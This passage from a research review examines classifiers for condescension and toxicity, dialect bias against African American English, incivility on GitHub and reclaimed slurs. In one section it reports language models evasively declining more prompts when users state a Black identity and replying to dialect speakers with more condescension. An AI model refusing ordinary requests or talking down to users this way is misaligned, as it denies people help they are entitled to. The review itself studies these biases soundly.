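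This happened, on a smaller scale, in the largest public test of condescension classifiers. *SemEval-2022 Task 4* (Perez-Almendros, Espinosa-Anke and Schockaert, 2022) describes the test, which was part of SemEval, a yearly series of competitions in which research teams run their software on the same language data. The organizers gave 77 teams the *Don't Patronize Me!* paragraphs for training and tested the results on new ones. They removed paragraphs with a final label of borderline from the test but kept them in the training data. They had annotated 3,898 new paragraphs, and one team counted 3,832 in the test, so they probably removed 66. That is a small share of the whole test, but a lot compared with the few hundred condescending paragraphs in it.

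### What classifiers have managed

The winning team's system got an F1 of 0.651. It caught 66% of the condescending paragraphs, and 65% of the paragraphs it flagged were condescending. The organisers' baseline, a standard model called RoBERTa with little tuning, got 0.491, and 35 of the 77 teams did no better. The scores depend heavily on the test and on how the model is trained. In the 2020 paper, RoBERTa reached 0.706 on the original paragraphs, higher than any team's score on the new paragraphs two years later.

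Overall accuracy can hide how often a classifier misses condescension. In *ML_LTU at SemEval-2022 Task 4*, Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2022) tested their system on paragraphs held back from training. It correctly classified 96.4% of the acceptable paragraphs but only 47.8% of the condescending ones. Because about nine in ten paragraphs were acceptable, its overall accuracy was roughly 92%. A program that never flagged anything would have scored about 90%.

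A model trained to detect toxicity was a poor starting point for detecting condescension. Xu (2022), in *Xu at SemEval-2022 Task 4*, trained an ordinary RoBERTa and a version specialised in toxic language on the competition's data. The ordinary version got an F1 of 0.546 and the toxicity version 0.388. The toxicity version caught 85% of the condescending paragraphs, but three out of four of its flags were wrong. Xu's explanation is that such models are too specialised in their own task. An operator who already has a toxicity scorer therefore shouldn't expect a little extra training to turn it into a condescension classifier.

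Context helped, though less than one might expect. Wang and Potts trained BERT on the quoted words with and without the text before them. On a test with 20 acceptable examples for each condescending one, the added text raised the average F1 over the two classes from 0.650 to 0.684. They take this as support for their view that context is decisive, but the added text was only the earlier part of the same comment, which shows what the writer had just said and little about who the reader was. They did not test whether a classifier would improve more if its input included facts about the reader, such as fifteen years of running servers.

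In *CPCLDetector*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2025) study condescension toward vulnerable groups in Chinese online videos. They argue that existing classifiers failed on some videos because the data left out viewers' comments, so they built a new dataset with 103,000 comments. Their classifier outperformed earlier ones. Like TalkDown, this approach uses the audience's reaction as evidence. It can't check a message before anyone has read it, but a forum could use replies to reassess messages that are already posted.

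### English and Mandarin

It is still unknown whether a condescension classifier can transfer between languages. *Patronizing and Condescending Language Detection in English and Mandarin* (Xiang, Wang and Cortés Lemos, 2026) reports scores only for English, despite its title. The team plans to adapt its system to a Chinese corpus of posts from the social platforms Weibo and Zhihu. Even a Mandarin score would be hard to interpret, because the English data are news paragraphs, so a drop could come from the change of language or the change of setting.

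For English, Xiang and colleagues used SemEval's 10,469 training paragraphs and held back a tenth for testing, including 105 condescending ones. Their first system, built on an older technique that represents each word with a fixed set of numbers, reached an F1 of 0.135. BERT reached 0.528, well below the 2022 winner's score on a different test.

To make up for the shortage of condescending examples, the team then added copies of each condescending paragraph with a word deleted or replaced by a synonym. Every variant lowered the F1. With nine altered copies per paragraph, BERT flagged nearly everything, and its F1 fell to 0.187. With three copies, it was 0.433 for deletions and 0.417 for synonyms. Xiang and colleagues suspect that the changes removed the nuance that made a sentence condescending. That seems plausible for the synonyms, since pity often depends on which of two synonyms the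 writer chose. Translating English training examples into Mandarin may lose this nuance too, because a translator replaces every word.

BERT wrongly flagged a factual report of a "crippling" drought as condescending, and it missed a sentence describing homeless children as "living like refugees in their own country". The missed sentence quotes somebody, and the team notes that annotators were inconsistent about whether quoted condescension counts. They also worry that an automatic system could flag people from disadvantaged groups for writing about their own lives. Their words might be identical to an outsider's pitying description, so the classifier would need to know who wrote them.

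### The limit that disagreement sets

Current language models are far more capable than BERT and RoBERTa and can read a whole thread, but greater capability would not remove disagreement among moderators. If 60 out of 100 competent moderators would call a message condescending and 40 would not, at least 40 will consider a classifier's label wrong, whichever label it gives.

Agreement between the annotators of *Don't Patronize Me!* gives a rough estimate of that limit. If we treat one annotator's labels as predictions and the other's as correct, the figures above (about 525 shared positives and 590 outright disagreements) give an F1 of about 0.64. The SemEval winner scored 0.651. The comparison is rough because the final labels combined both annotators' judgments with a referee's, and the two scores come from different paragraphs. But it suggests that the best system agreed with the labels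 about as well as the two trained annotators agreed with each other.

A classifier can still outperform a single annotator. In the Unhealthy Comments corpus, BERT predicted the combined judgment on condescension better than one annotator did (0.78 against 0.72). Combining several people's labels cancels some of their individual mistakes, and a classifier trained on thousands of combined labels learns something like the group's opinion. The stricter limit on its performance is how stable that opinion is. In the study of English hate speech by Lee and colleagues, majority labels from two random groups of five raters matched on only about 81% of posts, and no classifier can reliably match both groups on the rest.

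Disagreement among annotators does not explain all classifier errors. In *Don't Patronize Me!*, annotators agreed most about passages that admire people for being poor or disabled, a category called "the poorer, the merrier". The classifiers in that 2020 paper did worst on these passages, with an F1 of about 0.2 at best. A likely cause is that the data contained only 64 of them. In the 2022 competition, one team reached 0.47 on this category, but most of the others stayed below 0.2.

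An operator should therefore have a few moderators label the same sample of messages before judging a classifier. If their kappa is 0.4, a vendor that claims 95% accuracy on condescension probably used a test that left out the hard cases or contained very little condescension. This disagreement also affects how the operator should use the flags. Price and colleagues say that their corpus isn't designed to train models for live moderation without human involvement, and they suggest gentler uses, such as reminding writers how a comment might come across.

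### Narrowing the definition

Annotators may disagree partly because "condescending" is a vague word, and a narrower rule might reduce that disagreement. Wang and Potts found both general accusations, such as "You're so condescending," and objections to particular words in their data. They kept only the objections to particular words, which they considered a more objective basis for labels.

The definition has to be narrower, not just longer. Price and colleagues found that precise and more comprehensive definitions of their attributes were not more likely to produce agreement or better data. Relying mostly on annotators' own understanding, with a brief explanation beside the question, worked best.

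*Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) narrowly defines patronising answers for a language model that judges chatbots' answers. An answer is patronising if it provides help but assumes low competence, simplifies excessively or talks down to the user. One example begins "This is very easy, you just need to..." Two judges would probably agree on whether an answer contains such a phrase, but a nervous beginner may find the phrase reassuring, so better agreement wouldn't make the label right.

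The definition also requires the answer to offer help, which excludes some common forms of condescension, such as "Wow, you found the settings page all by yourself!" The prompt has a separate label for sarcastic or belittling answers, but sincere pity and well-meant praise don't fit that label either.

The forum's operator could tie the rule to the thread instead: "Do not explain a term that the person has already used correctly." Under this rule, the explanation of log files would be a violation if the administrator had quoted her logs in the bug report, but would be allowed for the beginner. Moderators could check this by scrolling up. The rule would not protect an expert who hadn't yet had a chance to show her expertise. It would also miss the put-down, which explains no term and only suggests that she find "someone with a technical background".

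## How dialect changes toxicity and tone scores

A narrower rule against condescension wouldn't help the writer of the forum's tease, who isn't condescending to anyone. The tease ("Bruh, you a clown lol. You been had the fix, it's right there in your logs.") risks a flag because it calls a friend a clown, and its dialect adds to the risk. Speakers of African American English (AAE) can leave out "are" ("you a clown"), use "be" for habits ("he be working") and repeat a negative ("ain't nobody"). None of these features is rude, but toxicity classifiers have often scored messages in AAE higher than messages in Standard American English, the variety most common among white Americans.

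Annotators read harmless messages in a dialect as offensive, so offensive labels in the training data become associated with the dialect's words. A model trained on those labels gives higher scores to other messages that contain the words. The system then flags or removes messages whose scores cross a threshold.

### Labels that follow the dialect

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) begins with pairs of remarks that mean the same thing. Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%, although speakers of African American English understand the second as a harmless way of saying the first.

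The researchers then examined two collections of tweets that other teams had built to train classifiers. Crowd workers had labelled about 25,000 tweets in one collection as hate speech, offensive or neither, and about 100,000 in the other as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these. Neither collection recorded the writers' dialect, so Sap and colleagues estimated it with a statistical model that had learned, from tweets' locations and census data, which words are typical of areas with many Black residents. The estimated probability of AAE correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection and at 0.35 with "abusive" in the larger one, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

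Part of this correlation arose when the tweets were collected, before anyone labelled them. The team that built the smaller collection searched Twitter for terms from an online list of hate speech, and annotators labelled 77% of the tweets "offensive". Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), two of whom were on that team, explain in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* that some of the AAE-related search terms were more common on Twitter than the other terms, so the collection contains too much AAE. A model trained on it therefore gets most of its examples of AAE from tweets that annotators called offensive.

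To test whether annotators also misread the dialect, Sap and colleagues had crowd workers rate 1,351 tweets. Some workers saw only the text, some also saw the tweet's likely dialect, and some were told to consider the writer's likely race. Workers said an AAE tweet could offend someone 42.5% of the time when they saw only the text, 33.1% when they also saw the dialect and 30.1% when told to consider the writer's race. Telling workers to consider race also reduced how often they said an AAE tweet offended them personally, from 26.9% to 18.0%, but showing them the dialect made no significant difference.

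A short note about dialect changed many labels, which suggests that the workers' first reading was partly due to unfamiliarity with the dialect. The experiment doesn't show that the new labels were more accurate. The sample included tweets that earlier annotators had called hateful or abusive, and workers may have excused some that deserved those labels. Sap and colleagues also acknowledge that people may change their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced, and three quarters of the workers were white.

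In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 Americans rate the same 15 posts. Five were harmless posts in AAE, such as one that begins "ain't no problem in cutting ppl off". White and Black annotators did not differ significantly in how offensive they found these five. The researchers note that Black Americans themselves vary in how they perceive AAE.

Annotators' beliefs were only weakly related to these ratings. People who scored higher on a questionnaire about racist beliefs were more likely to call the AAE posts racist, but the correlation was 0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation. They were less likely to call posts that were prejudiced against Black people racist, with a correlation of −0.57, which accounts for about a third of the variation. In a second study, 173 annotators rated 571 posts, many of which contained swearing or slurs.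 Conservative annotators rated the AAE posts in this set as somewhat more offensive and more racist than liberal annotators did. Prejudice therefore explains why some annotators overlook racism against Black people much better than it explains why annotators object to harmless AAE.

### From labels to removals

A simple classifier combines the evidence from each feature of a message. Suppose three features of the tease ("bruh", the missing "are" and "been had") are each 1.5 times as common in the toxic training messages as in the acceptable ones. Together, they multiply the odds that the message is toxic by 1.5 three times, or about 3.4. The forum's classifier gave the tease a score of 0.80, or odds of 4 to 1. Without the three features, the odds would be about 1.2 to 1, for a score of 0.54. With the threshold at 0.70, the forum would remove the tease in AAE but keep it in Standard American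 English. These numbers are invented, and modern classifiers combine words in more complicated ways, but they can pick up the same associations.

In their 2019 study, Sap and colleagues trained a classifier on each of the two collections and tested it on held-out tweets. In the table, "white-aligned" tweets are those whose words are typical of areas with many white residents. The last column gives the share of tweets not labeled "offensive" (or "abusive" for the larger collection) that the classifier wrongly labeled as such.

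| Collection | Tweets | Accuracy | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller ("offensive") | AAE | 94.3% | 46.3% |
| Smaller ("offensive") | White-aligned | 87.5% | 9.0% |
| Larger ("abusive") | AAE | 81.4% | 26.0% |
| Larger ("abusive") | White-aligned | 82.7% | 4.5% |

The true rates of wrong flags could be higher, because the test used the annotators' labels as the correct answers. If both the annotators and the classifier called a harmless AAE tweet offensive, it counted as a correct flag.

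The first classifier was more accurate on AAE tweets than on white-aligned tweets, even though it wrongly flagged 46.3% of the non-offensive AAE tweets. It misclassified only 5.7% of all AAE tweets, so non-offensive tweets made up at most about 12% of the AAE sample. The other 88% or more were labeled offensive, and a classifier that flags nearly all AAE tweets will look accurate on such a sample.

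The researchers also ran the classifiers on 56 million tweets without toxicity labels. The first classifier was more than twice as likely to call an AAE tweet offensive as a white-aligned one (38.7% against 18.5%). The often-quoted finding that AAE tweets are "up to two times" as likely to be labelled offensive comes from this result, so it describes the classifier's decisions rather than the annotators'. The ratio was 1.5 for a third set of tweets, from people who had reported their race in a survey.

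If 100 of the invented forum's 950 acceptable messages are again in AAE, a classifier with the table's second pair of error rates would wrongly flag 26 of those 100 and about 38 of the other 850. AAE speakers would write 11% of the acceptable messages but receive 40% of the wrong flags.

More recent work shows how the threshold affects such gaps. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, ran toxic-bert, a freely available toxicity classifier, on 10,000 tweets in AAE and 10,000 in Standard American English. The average toxicity score was 0.279 for AAE and 0.148 for Standard American English. Most tweets in both groups scored low, and the median AAE tweet scored only about 0.05, which would pass under any ordinary threshold. The difference in averages comes from a minority of AAE tweets with high scores, which are the ones an operator's threshold catches.

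Toxic-bert flagged a larger share of the AAE tweets than of the other sample at every threshold except the extremes. Raising the threshold can reduce the number of AAE speakers who lose messages, but it doesn't close the gap. Ghimire treated all 20,000 tweets as harmless, though some surely weren't, and did not match the two samples for topic or swearing, so the benchmark is better evidence of unequal flagging than of unequal error. Toxic-bert is also an older model, and its makers now recommend a successor.

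### How much of the gap is bias

All of these gaps could appear without any bias if the AAE tweets in the samples really were ruder. Sap and colleagues assumed in 2019 that tweets are equally toxic on average across dialects, and noted that checking this would require a deep understanding of norms about profanity.

Davidson and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each of five collections of labelled tweets, then ran the classifiers on samples from 1.1 million tweets by users who wrote mostly in AAE and 14.5 million by users who wrote mostly in white-aligned English. They made eleven comparisons, covering labels such as hate speech, harassment and sexism, and in nine of them the classifier applied the label to a significantly larger share of the AAE tweets. For example, the classifier trained on the smaller collection from the Sap study labelled 17.3% of the AAE tweets offensive, against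 6.5% of the white-aligned tweets, and 4.9% hate speech, against 1.9%. Feminist and anti-racist activists had labelled one of the five collections, but the classifier trained on it still labelled AAE tweets sexist almost twice as often as white-aligned ones.

The next comparison was limited to tweets that contained the same word. One such word was a slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed, in a spelling 15 times as common in the AAE tweets. Among tweets with this word, the classifier trained on the smaller collection labeled 57.8% of the AAE tweets hate speech, against 64.5% of the white-aligned ones, but it labeled more of the AAE tweets offensive. Together, the two labels covered more than 99% of the tweets in both groups, so the word alone was practically enough for a flag, and dialect affected only which label the tweet got.

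Words like this explain less than half of the overall gap. The slur and the other word that Davidson and colleagues tested, a common insult for women, appeared in at most 4% of the AAE tweets. The classifier flagged 22.2% of all AAE tweets and 8.4% of the white-aligned ones, a gap of nearly 14 percentage points, so the two words can account for about a quarter of it at most. Other swear words, differences in topic and harmless features of AAE must make up the rest, but we can't tell from the study how much each contributes.

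The way these studies identify AAE adds to the uncertainty. Sap's 2019 team, Davidson's team and Ghimire all used the same statistical model of dialect, which is based on words that are more common in areas with many Black residents. If those words included swear words, the model would select tweets with more swearing than AAE speakers generally use, and the gap would look larger than it is. The tweets from people who reported their own race avoid this problem, and they showed a smaller but still substantial gap.

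In *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022) trained two BERT-based classifiers on the same two collections that Sap's team had used and applied them to tweets that were very likely in AAE. They then used software to replace swear words with inoffensive words of similar meaning, which worked for about 6,000 tweets. This reduced the share of tweets that the classifiers labelled hateful, abusive or offensive by roughly 20 to 30%. Bose, Pandey and Fund repeated the experiment in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias* and broadly confirmed the result, but the size of the effect depended on how they chose the replacement words.

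If an operator's rule bans swearing, flags should drop when profanity is removed, so the drop alone doesn't prove bias. The drop is a problem if the rule bans hostility and the classifier treats swearing as a sign of it, since AAE speakers use some of these words for emphasis or affection.

Harris and colleagues also sorted tweets by four kinds of AAE grammar, including forms of "be" and "done" that Standard American English lacks. The classifiers' decisions followed similar patterns in all four, so which feature a tweet used seemed to matter little. If the forum's classifier worked the same way, "bruh" and "clown" would raise the tease's score far more than the missing "are".

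*A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, 2024) compared six scoring methods on text from Twitter, YouTube and two sets of spoken interviews. Instead of editing the text, the study used statistical controls for grammar, types of words and the meaning of each utterance. Most of the methods still scored AAE expressions differently. The interviews matter because the other findings come almost entirely from tweets, where people may write more provocatively than they talk.

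The evidence therefore supports a bias that is real but smaller than the raw ratios suggest. Classifiers flagged AAE more often in all five collections that Davidson and colleagues tested, and in tweets from people who reported their own race, partly because of words that AAE speakers don't regard as hostile. "Twice as likely" fairly describes how often certain classifiers flagged certain tweets, but it doesn't measure how often they were wrong, because nobody had people who know the dialect judge which tweets were really offensive.

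### Why equal accuracy isn't equal treatment

Some newer results look reassuring. Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2024), in *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, had three language models rate the toxicity of statements in 60 varieties of ten languages or language groups, including 11 varieties of English. They reported an average "dialectal consistency" of 96.22%. For each language, the measure is

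consistency = 1 − average of |accuracy on the standard variety − accuracy on a dialect|

Accuracy here is the share of a model's ratings that match human ratings of the original English statements. A consistency of 96% means accuracy on a dialect differs from accuracy on the standard variety by about 4 percentage points on average.

Consistency, measured as 100% minus the accuracy gap between dialects, can't show that a model treats dialects equally, because a model with nearly equal accuracy on both can still make different errors on each, as both models compared in *Safety-Flag* did. The classifier trained on the larger collection of tweets was 81.4% accurate on African American English (AAE) tweets and 82.7% accurate on white-aligned ones, which would give it a consistency of 98.7%. But it wrongly flagged 26.0% of the non-abusive AAE tweets and only 4.5% of the non-abusive white-aligned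 ones.

A useless model could also get a perfect consistency score. Faisal and colleagues rewrote the same statements in each dialect and kept the original human ratings, so a model that rated every statement "not harmful" would be 100% consistent and equally accurate in every dialect. The models they tested weren't that bad, but they matched the human ratings only 49% of the time.

Most of the dialect text was also artificial. A program applied grammatical rules to Standard English to produce the other ten English varieties, and machine translation produced most of the rest. The main exception came from a Dhaka Bengali speaker, who put statements into casual speech that software then transcribed. If flags depend mainly on word choice, as the experiment by Harris and colleagues suggests, a test that changes mostly grammar will miss much of the problem. Even so, among the English varieties,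 all three models did best on Standard English, with an average gap of 2 to 4 percentage points.

Classifiers need testing on Indian English and Singlish, the everyday English of Singapore, using text by native speakers and reporting false-positive and miss rates separately for each variety. Guard models need this testing as much as older classifiers do. In Sabadin and colleagues' study of eleven languages, the smaller Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged 52% of the harmless English test cases that contained reclaimed slurs. Reclaiming slurs is a habit of in-group speech, not a dialect, but the result suggests that newer training hasn't removed the tendency to judge text by individual words.

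### Large language models and AAE

A policy-conditioned classifier doesn't learn its labels from crowd workers' ratings of tweets, so it might avoid the bias those ratings introduce. But its underlying language model has learned from text in which AAE is rare. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) reviews research that found that AAE appears in 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training collections, and that automatic quality and toxicity filters remove a disproportionate share of it.

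Developers also use reward models, which score a language model's replies during training so that it learns to produce high-scoring ones. Haq and Saldías describe a 2025 study by Joel Mire and colleagues in which reward models were about 4% less accurate on text resembling AAE and often scored it lower than other text. Training with such a reward model steers a language model away from AAE, even if the developers don't intend it.

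*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) measured the effects of dialect on six freely available language models. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, translated 17,479 real tweets from African American English (AAE) into Standard American English and then back into AAE, giving three versions of each tweet. Three native speakers of AAE checked 2,000 of the examples and agreed in most cases that the meaning had survived.

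The six models labelled the sentiment of each version as positive, negative or neutral. When a model gave both AAE versions of a tweet the same label, it gave the Standard American English version a different label 13% to 48% of the time, depending on the model. For a forum, the equivalent would be a decision that changes when the writer says the same thing in another dialect.

The high end of that range probably overstates the effect of dialect. The published figures imply that the two worst models, Llama 3.1 70B and a version of DeepSeek-R1, gave the same label to the two AAE versions only about half the time. Models that unstable would often change their label after any rewording. The other four models gave matching labels to roughly 92% to 97% of the AAE pairs but only 78% to 85% of the pairs that crossed dialects, so changing the dialect clearly affected their labels beyond the noise.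 The study doesn't show which way the labels moved, so it can't establish that these models rate AAE as more negative.

When given the first part of a tweet, all six models also assigned a higher probability to the Standard American English continuation, even when the tweet had begun in AAE. Repeated negatives such as "ain't nobody" were associated with the strongest bias toward Standard American English in every model. Verb forms such as "he be working" had a smaller effect in the same direction.

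Harris and colleagues found that grammar hardly affected toxicity flags from classifiers whose training data were full of swear words. The 2026 study instead measured which wording a general-purpose model assigns a higher probability, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict. A model can assign "ain't nobody" a low probability without rating it as rude. It is not known whether a policy-conditioned classifier rates improbable wording as ruder, but an operator can test this by running the same message through the classifier in both dialects.

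Testing with a stated identity would not show how dialect changes scores. Haq and Saldías asked two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B, to complete 2,219 text fragments on sensitive topics in one sentence. In some prompts the user stated an identity ("I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive"), and in others the instruction was written in AAE or Singlish. Gemma declined 7.5 percentage points more often when the user claimed to be a Black man than a white man. Nearly all of these refusals were evasions, such as a request for the full prompt, and only 38 of the 1,743 were outright.

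Gemma gave 116 evasive replies when the instruction was in AAE and there was no stated identity, compared with 630 for the stated Black identity. Haq and Saldías call this a "dialect jailbreak", which seems too strong because the plain instruction in Standard American English produced 95 evasive replies. The stated identity raised the number, while the dialect hardly changed it. The study also used only one sentence per dialect, which the researchers wrote with help from a language model. It still shows that an operator who adds "I'm Black" to test messages will learn how a model reacts to that statement and little about how it treats people who write in AAE.

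Haq and Saldías cite a related finding by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues. Language models, including GPT-4, described Black people positively when a prompt mentioned race, but judged speakers negatively when dialect was the only sign of their race.

### When the assistant talks down

The operator's own assistant can also treat dialect speakers worse in its replies. Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, sent GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 everyday messages in standard American English, standard British English and eight other varieties, including AAE and Indian, Nigerian, Jamaican and Singaporean English. Native speakers of each variety rated the replies. They rated replies to the other eight varieties 15% worse for condescension, 25% worse for demeaning content, 19% worse for stereotyping and 9% worse for comprehension than replies to the two standard varieties.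 These are differences in ratings, so they don't mean that 15% of the replies were condescending.

The researchers counted distinctive features of each variety, such as characteristic words and sentence structures, in about 50 messages and in GPT-3.5's replies to them. Replies to messages in Standard American English had 78% as many of these features as the messages did. The figure was 72% for British English, 16% for Indian English, and 3% for both AAE and Singaporean English. A user who writes in AAE usually gets a reply in Standard American English, which isn't condescending in itself but may come across as a correction. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites a study in which Black users found such corrections hurtful.

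When asked to match the user's style, GPT-3.5 understood the messages less well and its replies contained more stereotypes. GPT-4's imitations were warmer and showed better comprehension than GPT-3.5's, but stereotyping was 18% worse. Fleisig and colleagues collected GPT-4 replies only with the instruction to imitate the user's style, so their study doesn't show how GPT-4 treated dialect speakers by default.

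The comparison between varieties has weaknesses too. The standard varieties came from Reddit posts, AAE from tweets, Singaporean English from text messages and Indian English from personal letters. A reply that suits a Reddit post may sound stiff in answer to a text message, whatever the dialect. Each variety also had different raters, and some groups may rate chatbots more harshly than others. Because the gaps are consistent across several qualities, these factors probably don't explain all of them, but they make the exact percentages uncertain.

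Haq and Saldías describe another study, by Elinor Poole-Dayan and colleagues, that found a similar tendency with stated identities. The researchers put short biographies of invented users before test questions. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 were more likely to answer in patronising language when the biography described someone with little education or weak English. The models in both studies are several generations old, and newer ones may be less condescending.

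An operator's two checks can therefore fail the same person in opposite ways. Suppose the writer of the tease, which the filter on users' posts has just blocked, asks the assistant in AAE why a backup keeps failing. The assistant replies in Standard American English and explains what a backup is. The filter on the assistant's replies lets this through because it contains no insult and several polite phrases. Raising the threshold on users' posts would have let the tease through, but it would not affect the reply.

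## How setting and register change what counts as uncivil

A classifier could flag teasing in any dialect. For example, "You're a clown, the fix is in your logs" is standard English and still contains an insult, but whether anyone should mind depends on where it appears and who reads it. Linguists call the way of speaking that goes with a situation a register. Legal letters, code reviews and game chats each have their own register, but operators often write one tone norm for all of them and ask everyone to be "civil", a word with two meanings.

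### Two meanings of incivility

In a 2004 study of online political discussion groups, Zizi Papacharissi distinguished incivility from impoliteness. She defined impoliteness as a breach of etiquette, such as swearing or typing in capitals, and incivility as denying others their standing in the discussion, for example by stereotyping a group or disputing its right to take part. She found that most messages in 287 threads were civil by this definition, and argued that demanding good manners overlooks the democratic value of heated discussion.

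Suppose the forum's operator moves a popular feature to the paid plan. One customer writes, "This is a goddamn disgrace, and whoever approved it should be ashamed." Another writes, "With respect, people on the free plan shouldn't get a say in this." If "no incivility" means good manners, a classifier should flag the first message and keep the second. Under Papacharissi's definition, it should keep the first and flag the second, because only the second customer tries to exclude anyone from the discussion.

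As with "rude", a policy-conditioned classifier has to infer which reading of "uncivil" the operator meant. The etiquette reading will flag a good deal of legitimate dissent, because angry people often swear. It also suits an operator that would rather not host angry complaints about its decisions.

### Heated threads on GitHub

Developers on GitHub routinely criticise one another's work, so the site is a good place to see how the two readings differ. Imran, Zita and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Predicting Derailment in Toxic Conversations on GitHub*, began with conversations that moderators had locked as too heated, off-topic or spam. Earlier annotators had marked comments in them for uncivil features such as impatience or mockery. GPT-4o classified each marked comment as toxic or not, given the preceding conversation and a definition of toxicity close to Perspective's public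 one. Two of the researchers then checked every comment that GPT-4o had labelled toxic.

The final set of 202 toxic threads contained 1,025 comments with uncivil features. Only 483 of these comments (47%) were toxic, and the share varied widely by feature.

| Feature | Comments | Judged toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Identity attack or name-calling | 26 | 85% |
| Vulgarity | 60 | 78% |
| Insult | 164 | 77% |
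| Entitlement | 74 | 65% |
| Irony | 47 | 47% |
| Bitter frustration | 368 | 31% |
| Impatience | 158 | 18% |

Frustration and impatience account for half of the uncivil comments, and only about a quarter of those were toxic. A filter that removed everything with an uncivil feature would have deleted more acceptable comments than toxic ones, even in threads that had gone badly wrong. Imran and colleagues add that mockery and irony can be friendly banter or a community joke. Their example of a "threat" is a warning that further replies will get someone blocked, which may be ordinary rule enforcement if a project's administrator writes it.

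The toxic shares may be a little low, because nobody checked the comments that GPT-4o labeled non-toxic. The figures also do not describe GitHub in general, since every comment comes from a thread that turned toxic.

In 127 of the threads, a milder uncivil comment came before the first toxic one, typically by two comments. Of these earlier comments, 45% expressed bitter frustration. An operator could therefore treat frustration as a sign that a moderator should step in, without deleting anything. The study did not follow frustrated comments in threads that stayed calm, so it doesn't show how often this would be a false alarm.

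*A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (Rahman, Imran and Damevski, 2026) examined 124,757 conversations from 340 projects and found 946 toxic ones, or 0.76%. Its definition separates hostility toward people from harsh language about code, tools or decisions, which can be acceptable if it stays professional. The forum's blunt request would be acceptable under this definition, because "Your guide is wrong" criticises a guide rather than a person.

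Two systems they tested had trouble with this distinction in opposite ways. Nemotron-3-Super, a general-purpose model with 120 billion parameters, flagged none of the 696 ordinary threads it judged, but it missed half of the 202 toxic threads from the 2025 study. It evidently didn't recognise the quieter hostility of software projects, such as dismissive replies and condescending code reviews. ToxiShield, a detector trained for software discussions, judged 5,000 newer conversations, about 200 of them toxic. Its published scores imply that it flagged roughly 720 conversations, 70 of them correctly. Rahman and colleagues found that it often flagged isolated frustration without considering the surrounding discussion.

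A third study counted swearing itself as toxic. Sarker, Turzo and Bosu (2025), in *The Landscape of Toxicity*, ran a software-specific classifier over 101.5 million comments on proposed code changes and flagged 0.74% of them. This rate isn't directly comparable to the 0.76% that Rahman and colleagues found, which was a share of conversations under a different definition. Sarker's team read a sample of the flagged comments and confirmed 532 as toxic. Of these, 58% contained profanity, 13% disparaged the writer's own work, and 9% were angry at software or other objects, such as a code change that had fallen into "conflict hell". Comments of the last two kinds often don't attack another person.

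The team also reports that gaming projects are "seven times more toxic" than others, but this figure is an odds ratio. After adjusting for other characteristics, gaming projects had about seven times the odds of being in the most toxic group rather than the least toxic one. Sarker and colleagues left gaming projects out of their later analyses partly because many of them don't consider profanity offensive. If so, much of the difference may come from judging game developers by the norms of office speech.

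### Friendly insults

Friends who insult each other for fun are using mock impoliteness, rude words that both speaker and hearer understand as friendly. In the 1980s, the linguist Geoffrey Leech explained that because the remark is obviously rude and untrue, the hearer infers that it expresses closeness instead. The joke fails if the insult might be true or the friendship is in doubt. An expert who overlooked a line in a log can laugh at being called a clown, but a beginner who has struggled with the same problem all week may suspect that the speaker means it.

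In some communities, trading insults is a well-developed skill. Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) compared toxicity scores for the Twitter accounts of prominent American drag queens and of white nationalists. According to Sabadin and colleagues' summary, a significant number of the drag queens' accounts scored as more toxic than the white nationalists'. Dias Oliva's team drew on queer linguistics, which regards mock impoliteness among drag queens as a way of coping with hostility from outsiders.

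The result probably combines two errors. The scorer rated banter too high, and it may also have rated calmly worded racism too low. In Papacharissi's terms, the banter was impolite and the racism was uncivil. The study compared scores for whole accounts, so it doesn't show what share of the drag queens' harmless tweets a site would have removed.

### Reclaimed slurs

Some communities have reclaimed slurs used against them as words of pride or affection. These slurs are harder for a classifier to judge than "clown", because the same word is still a serious attack when outsiders use it.

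*HateCheck* (2020), a set of test sentences by Paul Röttger and colleagues, includes harmless uses of slurs that Black people, gay people and women have reclaimed. Members of these groups confirmed that the sentences were realistic. One harmless example is "We fought hard for queer rights." The set also includes a hateful sentence with the same word, "That's only natural for a queer like you."

Röttger's team tested two research models and two commercial services. According to Sabadin and colleagues, these systems correctly classified only about 18% to 40% of harmless reclaimed uses of slurs, and the commercial services did worst. Random guessing would have got 50%. The systems classified harmless swearing almost perfectly, so they had learned to allow for innocent uses of swear words but not of slurs. The smaller Qwen3Guard, released in 2025, got 48% of the reclaimed uses right, better than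 all four older systems but no better than guessing.

*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested four general-purpose models, four moderation systems and Perspective on 300 social media posts, each containing one of three slurs and labelled by at least five people from the community concerned. The systems' kappa with the annotators' majority label ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, so some agreed with the community less often than chance would predict. Nearly all had a negative kappa for the slur that Black speakers have reclaimed. WildGuard, a moderation model built to screen requests to chatbots, flagged every reclaimed use of all three slurs.

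About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been 59% accurate. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation system did better, and only after the researchers added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt. The definitions improved four systems but made two others worse, and the remaining two moderation systems could not use them.

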